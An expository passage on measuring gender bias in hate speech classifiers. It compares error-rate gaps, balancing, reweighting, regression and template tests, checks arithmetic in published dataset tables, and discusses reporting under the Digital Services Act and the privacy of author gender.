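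A more direct reply is that people whose harmless posts are removed are harmed whatever the cause. With an FPR of 4.8% for women and 13.2% for men, the classifier removes 48 of every 1,000 harmless posts by women and 132 of every 1,000 by men. For the men who wrote the extra 84 posts, the harm is the same whether the reason was their gender or their vocabulary. The grading example also starts after the papers are written, and the same paper would get the same grade in either section, but a moderation rule affects people before they write. A man who wants to join a discussion in his usual style faces a higher risk of removal than a typical woman, and can avoid it only by changing how he writes.

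Long concedes part of this. A high FPR can do a community harm that grows as more of its members suffer mistakes, and it can lead others to generalise about the group. These harms could justify a higher threshold for that group. The disagreement is then partly about whether the harms belong in the definition of fairness or in the weight given to each error. Both views can support taking action when a platform removes far more harmless posts from one group.

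Adjusting for profanity may also hide the bias. In an example from Sap and colleagues, Perspective API in 2019 gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, and the equivalent "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of African American English understand as harmless, a score of 95%. A tester who compared only sentences containing "ass" could find equal scores for every group and conclude that the tool was fair, even though the penalty on that word harms people who use it harmlessly. Pfohl and colleagues similarly warn that a comparison that controls for the classifier's inputs may not distinguish a gap due to a badly fitted model from one due to real differences in the data.

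Whether it is fair to adjust for profanity therefore depends on whether profanity signals hate equally well in both groups, and the answer depends on the labels. Suppose annotators mistook half of the men's harmless profane posts for hate. Then 67% of men's profane posts would be labeled hateful, the same share as women's. The men's recorded hate rate would rise from 20% to 36%, and their measured FPR would fall from 13.2% to 9%. The annotators' mistakes would look like a difference in how men and women behave, and adjusting for that difference would make the classifier seem fairer than it is.

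## Correcting for unequal hate rates: balanced test sets, reweighting and regression

Corrections for unequal hate rates compare women's and men's posts as if both groups had the same hate rate or the same mix of content. They all take the labels as given, so they can't fix annotators' mistakes. The methods differ in how much data they discard and in what the corrected gap means.

### Deleting posts until the hate rates match

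The earlier worked example had 1,000 posts by women, 20% of them hateful, and 1,000 by men, 40% of them hateful. Deleting 200 of the women's harmless posts and 200 of the men's hateful ones at random leaves 200 hateful and 600 harmless posts for each gender, a hate rate of 25%. The expected results are:

| Measure | Women, before | Men, before | Both, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | .67 | .84 | .73 |
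| F1 | .73 | .82 | .76 |
| Flag rate | .24 | .38 | .28 |
| Accuracy | .88 | .86 | .88 |
| FPR | .10 | .10 | .10 |
| FNR | .20 | .20 | .20 |

The gaps in the first four measures disappear. The shared values apply only at that hate rate, though.

Random deletion leaves the expected FPR and FNR unchanged. If these rates differed between women and men before balancing, they still differ afterwards, and the estimates are noisier.

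A tester could go further and cut all four combinations of gender and label to the size of the smallest. If the hate rates were equal in Huang's Italian test set of about 236 posts, the smallest combination would be the 17 hateful posts by women, and the cut would leave 68 posts. With an FNR of 40% and an FPR of 15%, the standard error of the FNR gap would rise from 14 to 17 points and that of the FPR gap from 6 to 12. The tester would lose 70% of the data without any benefit, because there would be no difference in hate rates to correct.

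### Weighting posts by label

Weighting keeps every post but counts some more than others. The weights that Zhang and colleagues gave to training posts also work here. They give both genders a hate rate of 30% by counting women's hateful posts 1.5 times and men's 0.75 times, with smaller adjustments to the harmless posts. For both genders, precision becomes 77% and the flag rate becomes 31%.

Applying these weights to a test set changes only the scoring, but applying them in training changes the classifier, sometimes for the worse. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which reweighting raised the false negative rate (FNR) of a minority group with more positive cases by 6 points. That rise accounted for about three quarters of the apparent gain in FNR equality.

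Unequal weights make the results less certain. *weightflow* (2026), which describes software for weighting surveys, measures the loss with the effective sample size,

n(effective) = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the example, the 1,000 weighted posts by women give as precise an estimate as about 941 equally weighted ones, and the men's posts as precise an estimate as 960. The loss is small because the weights vary little. If only 2% of the women's posts were hateful, the 1,000 posts would be equivalent to 200.

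The formula is a rough guide. *balance* (2023), a paper on similar software, points out that it assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. The formula also doesn't apply to FPR and FNR here, because all posts with the same gender and label have the same weight, so weighting changes neither the rates nor their standard errors.

A tester who knows the FPR and FNR for each gender can calculate precision, F1, accuracy and flag rate at any hate rate set equal across genders, so label weighting adds no evidence about the classifier.

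### Weighting posts by content

Equal hate rates leave the gap produced by the profanity-sensitive classifier untouched. Its FPR is 2% on plain posts and 30% on profane ones, which make up 10% of women's harmless posts and 40% of men's. Suppose the tester weights the posts so that 25% of each gender's harmless posts are profane. Then, for women and men alike,

FPR = 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.09.

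After reweighting, each profane post by a woman counts 2.5 times. With 1,000 harmless posts by each gender, the effective sample size is 800 for women and 914 for men. For women, this implies a standard error of 1.0 point, but calculating the error directly from the profane and non-profane posts gives 1.2. The effective sample size understates the error because the classifier's decisions vary most on the heavily weighted posts.

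Choosing 25% does not affect this gap, because the classifier treats profanity the same way for both genders. If it flagged 40% of men's profane harmless posts and 30% of women's, the gap would be 1 point at the women's mix, 2.5 points at 25% and 4 points at the men's mix. A corrected gap is therefore hard to interpret unless the mix is also reported.

### Estimating the weights with a second model

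Real posts differ in far more than profanity, and a tester can't sort them all into cells by hand. Pfohl and colleagues estimate the weights with a model that predicts the author's group. For women's FPR, the method works like this:

1. Choose what to hold constant, such as topic or profanity.
2. Train a model to estimate, from that information alone, the probability that a woman wrote each harmless post.
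3. Weight every harmless post in the test set, including the men's, by that probability. The weighted set then has the women's mix of content.
4. Subtract the FPR of the weighted set from the ordinary FPR on women's posts.
5. Put a confidence interval around the difference. Pfohl and colleagues used a bootstrap with 10,000 resamples.

In the profanity example, women wrote 100 of the 500 profane harmless posts and 900 of the 1,500 plain ones, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.6. The weighted set is 10% profane and has an FPR of 4.8%, the same as the women's rate. Without weights, the women's rate is 4.2 points below the overall rate of 9%.

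The weighted set includes the women's own posts, which shrinks any real difference. If the classifier flagged 40% of men's profane harmless posts and 30% of women's, the direct gap at the women's mix would be 1 percentage point, but this method would give 0.8. The gap shrinks more for a gender that wrote most of the posts, because its posts are then compared mostly with themselves.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a related method to explain why a model performs worse in one setting than in another. It compares both groups on a shared mix that counts each kind of content only to the extent that both groups produce it. If a kind of content makes up a share p of women's posts and q of men's, its share of the mix is proportional to p × q/(p + q). When the groups are equally large, the tester weights each woman's post by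 the probability that a post with that content came from a man, and each man's post by the probability that it came from a woman.

In the example, the shared mix is 18% profane and gives both genders an FPR of 7.1%. The original gap of 8.4 points then has three parts:

- 2.3 points between the women's own mix and the shared mix,
- 0 points between women and men on the shared mix,
- 6.1 points between the shared mix and the men's own mix.

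Only the middle part would show that the classifier errs more often for one gender on comparable posts.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data, using a drop in accuracy whose cause they knew. They trained a model on West Virginia data to predict employment, leaving out education, which differs between West Virginia and Maryland. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method correctly attributed much of the drop to a changed relationship between the model's inputs and employment. A model that included education was 70% accurate in Maryland.

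Pfohl and colleagues tested their version on simulated groups, with 20,000 test cases per setting. For models that did not receive the group as an input, weighting by label removed the differences only under label shift. Weighting by the input features removed them under covariate shift and when the groups' features hardly overlapped. On Californian census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity, the features explained more of the differences in predicting high income than in predicting enrolment in public health insurance. The shared-mix weights gave broadly similar results. Neither paper applied its method to hate speech.

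### Why the groups must overlap

The problem with the simulated groups that hardly overlapped can also arise in tests on text. If a model can predict almost perfectly from a post's content whether its author is a woman, the weights are close to 1 for women's posts and 0 for men's. The weighted set then consists of the women's posts alone, and the difference is zero regardless of how the classifier behaves.

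Reweighting to the shared mix fails more visibly, because a low effective sample size reveals the problem. Suppose 90% of the women's harmless posts are on topics that no man in the dataset discusses, and vice versa. Only 100 of every 1,000 harmless posts by each gender can then be compared. If the classifier wrongly flags a quarter of the posts on men's topics and a twentieth of those on women's, no weighting could show whether it reacts to the topics or to signs of the author's gender. Testers should check how well the second model predicts gender before they trust a corrected gap of zero.

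The cruder method of weighting women's posts directly to match the mix of men's posts divides by the probability that a woman wrote each post, so a few posts with a probability near zero can dominate the result. The weights of Pfohl and colleagues and of Cai and colleagues avoid this problem because neither method divides by a probability close to zero.

### Regression and matching

Regression can hold several things constant at once. For the FPR gap, the tester takes only the harmless posts and fits

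flagged = b₀ + b₁ × woman + b₂ × profane + error,

where each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The coefficient b₁ is the gap between women and men with profanity held constant. The same regression on hateful posts, with "missed" in place of "flagged", gives the FNR gap. Sun and colleagues used a logistic version.

Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta (2021), in *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference*, show that linear regression is a form of weighting. Its coefficient equals the difference between two weighted averages, and the weights depend on the groups and the controls but not on the outcomes. By their formula, the regression in the profanity example compares women and men at a mix of 18% profane, the same as the shared mix above. Fitting separate regressions for women and men, then averaging the predictions over all harmless posts, changes the mix to 25% profane.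 The choice of regression therefore sets the reference mix, perhaps without the analyst noticing. For the classifier that flags 40% of men's profane harmless posts and 30% of women's, the single regression would give a gap of 1.8 points and the separate ones 2.5.

Regression is convenient, but it can extrapolate beyond the data. Suppose it controls for the number of swear words in a post, and no post by a woman in the dataset has more than two. The regression extends the straight line fitted to women's posts to posts with six swear words, and its output doesn't show that the dataset has no such posts by women. Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta point out that the weights implied by regression can be negative, which never happens in matching or in the weighting methods above. Regression also doesn't solve the problem of prolific authors, so its standard errors must allow for correlation between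 posts by the same person.

Matching pairs each post by a woman with a comparable post by a man and drops the rest. In the earlier example of two forums with different hate rates, suppose each forum has 1,000 posts, and men wrote 750 on the first and 250 on the second. Matching by forum leaves 250 posts by each gender on each forum. Both genders then have a hate rate of 30%, but matching discards half the data. Matching by source would make sense for the English part of the Multilingual Twitter Corpus, which combines several teams' datasets. The keyword comparison by Davidson and colleagues was a form of matching on content, and several of the gaps between dialects remained.

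### Controls that depend on gender

In a study of a medical treatment, researchers adjust for what was true of patients beforehand, such as their age. An author's gender comes before almost everything about a post. Age and country, which the Multilingual Twitter Corpus records, are not consequences of gender, but topic and style may be. Holding them constant changes the question:

| Held constant, besides the label | What the remaining gap describes |
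|---|---|
| Nothing | How much more often the classifier flags harmless posts by one gender |
| Source | The same, within one collection of posts |
| Source and topic | The same, when women and men write about the same subjects |
| Source, topic and profanity | The same, when they also swear equally often |
| The whole text | Nothing, because the gap is always zero |

The last row holds for any classifier that sees only the text and gives identical posts identical scores, so adding controls until the gap vanishes does not show that the classifier is fair. In the profanity example, the gap of 8.4 points and the gap of zero are both correct. The 8.4-point gap describes what happens to people who write harmless posts, while the zero gap shows that the classifier scores profanity the same way whoever wrote it.

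Such a control can also create a gap. Suppose a fifth of each gender's harmless posts are angry, and the classifier flags only the angry ones, so the FPR is 20% for both. A fifth of the women's posts are about politics, and these are the same posts as their angry ones. Half of the men's posts are about politics, and a fifth of their posts on any topic are angry. If the tester weights both genders to 35% politics, the women's angry posts count for more and their FPR rises to 35%, while the men's stays at 20%.

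### Test sets written from templates

Researchers can also build a test set from templates. A template such as "I hate all [group]" yields one sentence per group with the same intended label, so every group has the same number of sentences and the same hate rate. In *Measuring Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Sobhani, Sengupta and Delany (2023) generated 3,006 sentences this way, half of them abusive, with 1,002 each using female, male and gender-neutral words. They used templates because their three Twitter datasets had no gender labels.

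Nascimento, Cavalcanti and Da Costa-Abreu (2024), in *Gender bias detection on hate speech classification*, give another reason. A test set drawn from the same collection as the training set is likely to share its bias. If most posts with the word "wife" are hateful in both sets, a classifier that treats "wife" as a sign of hate will do well on the test. The researchers filled 400 HateCheck templates, plus others from an earlier study, with 24 words, half of them for women and half for men. Removing duplicates left 10,728 sentences, of which 7,776 (72%) were hateful, so the set has label skew. If the duplicates were evenly spread, each word has 324 hateful and 123 harmless sentences, and there is no group label gap.

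A balanced test set can still have wrong labels. "I hate all women" is plainly hate speech, but the 24 words also include "uncle", and "I hate all uncles" is much less clearly hate speech. Borkan and colleagues, who tested their measures on both templates and real comments, stress that such tests assume reliable labels.

Nascimento and colleagues averaged the equality differences over the 24 words, so their scores don't necessarily measure a gap between women and men. Their highest reported FPED, 0.237, came from a decision tree trained on a dataset of hate against women and immigrants. If the classifier had treated all the women's words alike and all the men's words alike, that score would mean a gap of 47 percentage points between the genders' false positive rates. But differences between "wife" and "girl", and between "husband" and "boy", could produce the same score with no overall gender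 gap.

Wang and Song avoid this ambiguity by comparing decisions sentence by sentence. Changing only the group altered one model's decision in 10.5% of the hateful templates and another model's in 0.9%.

All these test sets vary the gender mentioned in a sentence, not the gender of its author. Huang and colleagues built the Multilingual Twitter Corpus because earlier fairness tests relied mainly on synthetic text with no information about authors.

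### Changing the author instead of the words

The equivalent experiment for author gender would change who wrote a post and nothing else. With a language model, a tester can do this by stating the author's gender in the prompt. Malik, Ng and colleagues did the same for ethnicity in *Who Speaks Matters* (2024), using 3,000 real posts, 600 of them hateful. They put a phrase such as "The Indian person said" before each post, or had a model rewrite the post in a dialect. The phrase changed about 2% of GPT-4-turbo's decisions, and the rewriting changed 8% to 11%. For Llama-3-8B, a small model, the phrase alone changed 12% to 24% of decisions. All the models tested are now old, but the design still works.

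This method needs two changes to test for author gender. Malik and colleagues compared marked posts with unmarked ones, so some decisions may have changed because the marker turned the post into a quotation. Comparing posts marked "A woman wrote" with the same posts marked "A man wrote" would remove that problem. The tester should also count the changes in each direction, since a model that switches ten posts to hateful and ten to harmless has the same flag rate for both genders.

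If the classifier sees each post twice, once with a woman as the stated author and once with a man, the hate rates and group sizes match exactly. The comparison is also more precise than one between separate posts by women and men. Suppose a model flags 15 of 1,000 harmless posts only when the stated author is a man, and 5 only when the stated author is a woman. The gap in false positive rate (FPR) is 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 0.45 points. With 1,000 separate posts by each gender and an FPR of 10%, the standard error would be 1.3 points.

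A changed decision can be correct when a post contains a reclaimed slur, because the right label depends on who wrote it. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* therefore includes the sentence "An ingroup member wrote the following post" in some of its prompts. The tester has to label each version of such a post separately.

Rewriting posts in a more feminine or masculine style would also test how a classifier responds to differences in how women and men write, but a rewrite can change the meaning. In one example from Malik and colleagues, the "British" version turned a wish to shoot children into a remark that a good bashing would sort them out, and the model no longer classified it as hateful.

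Researchers could instead ask equal numbers of women and men to respond to the same news story, once with a harmless post and once with a hostile one. This would balance the genders and, if annotators agreed with the assigned labels, equalize their hate rates, while letting participants choose their own words. But people may write differently for a study than they do online, and the researchers would be asking volunteers to write abuse.

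## What to report about a dataset so that a fairness result can be read

The data table in Huang's 2022 paper is more informative than many. For each language, it gives the number of posts, their average length, the share written by women and the share labelled hateful. Multiplying each share by the number of posts gives the last two columns below.

| Language | Posts | Female share | Hate rate | Posts by women | Hateful posts |
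|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44,253 | .498 | .355 | 22,038 | 15,710 |
| Spanish | 4,831 | .455 | .357 | 2,198 | 1,725 |
| Italian | 2,361 | .310 | .235 | 732 | 555 |
| Portuguese | 1,852 | .554 | .222 | 1,026 | 411 |

A reader can see from this that the Italian and Portuguese datasets have only a few hundred hateful posts each, and that about a tenth of those went into the test set. But without the joint table, the reader can't tell who wrote the hateful posts.

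Even to judge how precise an FNR gap is, a reader needs the hate rate for each gender. The Italian test set has about 55 hateful posts. If women's hate rate were half of men's, women would have written about 10 of those posts, and with an FNR of 40% the standard error of the gap would be 17 points. If women's rate were twice men's, they would have written about 26, and the standard error would be 13 points. The paper also leaves out the number of authors and the error counts behind each score.

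### Two versions of one corpus

Huang took the hate speech data from the Multilingual Twitter Corpus, but the figures differ from those that Huang and colleagues published with the corpus in 2020. The numbers of hateful posts are again calculated from the published shares.

| Language | Posts, 2020 | Posts, 2022 | Hate rate, 2020 | Hate rate, 2022 | Hateful posts, 2020 | Hateful posts, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
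| English | 83,077 | 44,253 | .370 | .355 | 30,738 | 15,710 |
| Italian | 5,671 | 2,361 | .195 | .235 | 1,106 | 555 |
| Spanish | 4,831 | 4,831 | .397 | .357 | 1,918 | 1,725 |
| Portuguese | 1,852 | 1,852 | .205 | .222 | 380 | 411 |
| Polish | 10,919 | – | .089 | – | 972 | – |

The 2022 paper doesn't explain the changes. Its only comment on coverage is a footnote saying that the availability of the data providers limits the number of languages.

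Deleted tweets could explain why the English and Italian datasets are smaller, but not why the Spanish one has the same number of posts and about 190 fewer hateful ones. The female share of the Spanish posts also changed, from .463 to .455. Either some posts, labels and inferred genders changed, or at least one of the tables is wrong. Calculating the hate rate from the training set alone wouldn't explain a four-point change, because that rate would rarely differ from the full rate by more than a point.

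Different data could therefore explain some of the rise in the RNN's Spanish gender score between the two papers. Sun and colleagues used the English version with 83,077 tweets in 2025, so both English versions remain in the literature. To identify its test set precisely, a paper has to say which version of the Multilingual Twitter Corpus it used.

### Arithmetic checks on published tables

A joint table also lets readers catch mistakes. Maronikolakis and colleagues published the number of posts for each combination of gendered wording and dialect, where the dialects are Standard American English and African American English:

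| Dataset | Reads as | Total given | Standard | African American | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Masculine | 2,716 | 1,279 | 3,157 | 4,436 |
| Davidson | Feminine | 2,338 | 1,240 | 1,172 | 2,412 |
| Founta | Masculine | 26,307 | 13,486 | 971 | 14,457 |
| Founta | Feminine | 13,615 | 13,257 | 787 | 14,044 |
| HateXplain | Masculine | 4,509 | 4,145 | 250 | 4,395 |
| HateXplain | Feminine | 1,103 | 2,376 | 240 | 2,616 |

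In four of the six rows, the total is smaller than the sum of the dialect subgroups, which can't be right. A larger total would be possible, because some posts may fit neither dialect. In HateXplain, the total of 1,103 is also the number given for all posts in African American English, so somebody probably copied it into the wrong column. The paper's text repeats the mistake by reporting four times as many masculine posts as feminine ones, while the subgroups suggest a ratio of at most 1.7.

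The label percentages have a similar problem, and it changes a result. In Founta, 86.2% of the 13,257 feminine posts in Standard American English are neutral. Those neutral posts alone would be at least 84% of all 13,615 feminine posts, but the published share of neutral feminine posts is 71.0%. When "offensive" and "hateful" are merged into one positive label, feminine posts are positive more often than masculine ones in the published totals for both Founta and Davidson. Recalculated from the subgroups, the positive shares are 17% for feminine and 18% for masculine posts in Founta, and 71% and 74% in Davidson. The higher feminine rate may therefore only be an error in the totals. Masculine posts still have the higher rate of "hateful" labels in all three datasets after recalculation.

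The Davidson subgroups also imply that about 65% of the gendered tweets read as masculine, not 54%. Balancing the training data by gender may therefore have changed that dataset more than the totals suggest.

Readers can check even a single percentage if they know how many posts it is based on. Among the 240 feminine posts in African American English in HateXplain, the published share of neutral posts is 44.4%. No whole number of posts gives that figure, since 106 out of 240 is 44.2% and 107 is 44.6%. The three percentages published for this group (44.4%, 50.0% and 5.6%) would fit 18 posts, split 8, 9 and 1.

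In the 2020 corpus paper, two of the 20 gender scores don't equal the sum of their parts. For logistic regression in Polish, the difference is trivial (.309 printed, .311 recalculated). In Spanish, an FNED of .131 and an FPED of .061 add up to .192, but the printed total is .292. The printed total makes the Spanish classifier look nearly as biased as the Polish one, while the recalculated total is close to the Italian classifier's .165. The printed total is also close to the 27.2 points that logistic regression scored in Spanish in 2022, so a reader could mistake the similarity for a successful replication.

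None of these checks needed the underlying posts. They were possible because the papers printed the parts as well as the totals.

### A model reporting table

The next two tables describe an invented dataset of 10,000 posts. Each line is there to prevent a particular misreading.

| Line | Women | Men | Gender unknown | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors, training / test | 1,280 / 320 | 1,520 / 380 | 200 / 50 | Every post is an independent case |
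| Hateful posts, training / test | 480 / 120 | 1,100 / 275 | 160 / 40 | Both genders have the overall hate rate |
| Non-hateful posts, training / test | 2,720 / 680 | 3,300 / 825 | 240 / 60 | FPR and FNR are equally precise |
| Share of hateful test posts by the ten most active authors | 15% | 30% | 35% | A few people's style is typical of their gender |
| Hateful test posts, caught / missed | 90 / 30 | 220 / 55 | 30 / 10 | A gap in precision is a gap in error rates |
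| Non-hateful test posts, flagged / not flagged | 68 / 612 | 66 / 759 | 9 / 51 | A small gap means that the classifier works |

The second table gives information about the whole dataset, along with the gaps. The intervals assume a design effect of 1.5, because some authors wrote several posts.

| Line | Entry | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 1.1; 212 posts removed and 40 relabelled since 1.0 | Two papers with the same dataset name used the same data |
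| Source and sampling | Replies to news accounts; 6,000 drawn at random, 4,000 with a published list of search terms | The hate rates show how women and men behave |
| Labels | Three annotators saw only the text; "offensive" counts as not hateful | "Hateful" means the same in every dataset |
| Split | By author | A classifier that recognises authors has learned to recognise hate |
| Author gender | From first names; wrong for 6% of posts assigned to women and 5% of those assigned to men | The measured gap is the full gap |
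| FPR gap, women minus men | +2 points (95% interval −2 to 6) | Any gap above zero is a real one |
| FNR gap, women minus men | +5 points (95% interval −6 to 16) | A gap that isn't significant is zero |

With the raw counts, a reader can calculate measures that the tester left out. Precision here is 57% for women and 77% for men, but the test set's hate rates also differ, at 15% for women and 25% for men. If both hate rates were 20% and each group's error rates stayed the same, precision would be 65% and 71%. Most of the 20-point gap therefore comes from the difference in hate rates.

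The column for unknown gender also matters, because those posts have a hate rate of 40% and an FPR of 15%, both higher than for either gender. A paper that dropped them without saying so would describe a set of authors whose posts are hateful less often than the posts its classifier has to label.

If the original labels had three values, the table should give a count for each, so readers can merge them as they choose. The training counts don't apply to a language model that receives only a prompt, but the tester should report the prompt and whether it contained posts from the dataset.

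### What existing documentation frameworks ask for

Most of these lines fit into documentation that researchers already use. In a data statement, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, the creators of a language dataset describe how they chose the texts, who wrote them and who annotated them. A datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed, includes questions about whether a dataset identifies groups such as women and men, how it does so and how the groups are distributed. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019, contain a model's performance for separate groups and for combinations of groups.

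A dataset's creators could complete the first two frameworks without counting the hateful posts by women. "Women wrote 49.8% of the posts" is a good answer to the question about distribution, but it doesn't show how many of each gender's posts are hateful. A model card would normally contain the error rates by gender, though not necessarily the counts behind them. This isn't really a fault, since the frameworks are general, but a fairness test also needs a table of post counts by gender and label.

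Huang and colleagues announced a data statement for their corpus, along with the probabilities that Face++ assigned to each inferred attribute. A tester could use those probabilities to check whether a gap persists among authors whose gender Face++ inferred with high probability.

A disaggregated evaluation reports a system's performance separately for each group. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) argue that the designers of such evaluations should document their choices, including who ran the test, which part of the system they tested and whether they tested it in a laboratory or in actual use. In moderation, for example, a classifier may only send posts to a human, whose decisions could widen or narrow the classifier's gap between groups.

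They also separate confirmatory from exploratory evaluations. In a confirmatory evaluation, the testers state a hypothesis and account for everything else that could affect performance, which is hard to do. In their view, most well-known evaluations are exploratory. The model table should have a line for the type of evaluation, because the number of comparisons affects how surprising a large gap is. The 2020 corpus paper contains 128 equality differences, from four classifiers, two kinds of error and 16 combinations of language and author attribute. If no real gap existed and the testers had applied a 5% significance test to each difference, about six would have come out significant by chance.

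### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Platforms have far more data than researchers do, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires them to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. Under the template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), platforms report accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier.

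These duties do not include a breakdown by the author's gender or by any other group of authors. The template's category for online violence against women concerns the people attacked. Platforms must count incitement against women in that category rather than under general hate speech.

By comparison, Barocas and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration requires separate clinical trial results by race, gender and age.

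The breakdown by language has the same weakness as a comparison of precision between genders. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and flags 1% of harmless ones in two languages. If 1% of posts are hateful in the first language and 3% in the second, its precision is 45% in the first and 71% in the second. A reader needs the hate rate for each language to see that the classifier is equally good at both.

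In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy considers the accuracy indicators published so far essentially meaningless and objects that the law doesn't require precision and recall. The Act's wording doesn't, but the Commission asks for both in its template where moderation is automated. Platforms may still not calculate them from a good sample. To measure recall, a platform has to label posts it left up as well as those it removed.

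Davy makes a stronger case against using successful appeals as a substitute for precision, because some groups appeal more than others. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 100 posts by women and 100 by men, and restores every post whose author appeals. If 15% of the women and 30% of the men appeal, the platform records 15 mistakes for women and 30 for men, although it made the same number of mistakes for each.

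The regulation handles versions and totals better than most research practice does. Platforms must mark each revised report with its version and date and keep all versions public for at least five years, and the subcategories in a report must add up to the total. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) checks Instagram's DSA reports for consistency and treats inconsistencies as possible signs of misreporting or poor governance. If dataset creators followed the same rules on versions, readers would not have to guess why the Spanish hate rate changed.

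### Privacy of author gender

One objection is that researchers shouldn't record the gender of people who write hateful posts, let alone publish it. Many of these people never agreed to take part in research. A dataset that links each post to a hate label and the writer's gender and age attaches personal details to accusations of hate speech. Removing user names offers limited protection as long as people can still find a post by searching for its wording. Maronikolakis and colleagues warn that others could misuse tools that infer gender from text, and that this could expose people who already face hateful attacks.

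In 2022, Huang addressed privacy concerns by hashing the document identifiers, replacing user mentions and links with generic symbols, and publishing only aggregated results. Almost everything in the model table could be published under that policy. The joint table consists of four totals, and the share of posts by the most active authors is a single percentage for each gender. Privacy is a strong reason not to release gender post by post, but it is not a good reason to leave out the totals.

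Very small totals are an exception. If a dataset from one local forum has three hateful posts by women, people who know the forum may be able to guess who wrote them. Hiding that number doesn't help if the paper also gives the total number of hateful posts and the number by men, since anyone can subtract. If the paper gives all the row and column totals for two genders and two labels, readers can work out the other three cells from any one. The tester would have to hide all four cells or combine the forum with others. This loses little, because three posts are too few to estimate the FNR.

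Outsiders can't use totals to test a new classifier or to resample authors for a confidence interval. A table with one row per unnamed author, giving gender and the number of errors on that person's posts, would allow the resampling without releasing any text. Readers could still identify an extreme case from it, such as the user with 1,927 racist tweets, so the dataset's creators would have to group the highest counts or leave those authors out. The team that holds the data could test new classifiers itself and publish the counts.

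The choice is harder for platforms. One that already asks users for their gender could calculate these totals without collecting anything new, although users may not expect that use. A platform that doesn't ask would have to infer gender for millions of people, and it could just as easily use those guesses for advertising. A survey of volunteers seems better in that case. The platform could ask a random sample of authors for their gender, explain why, and separate the answers from their accounts after counting the errors. People who wrote hateful posts might refuse more often than others, so the report should include the response rate for each label.
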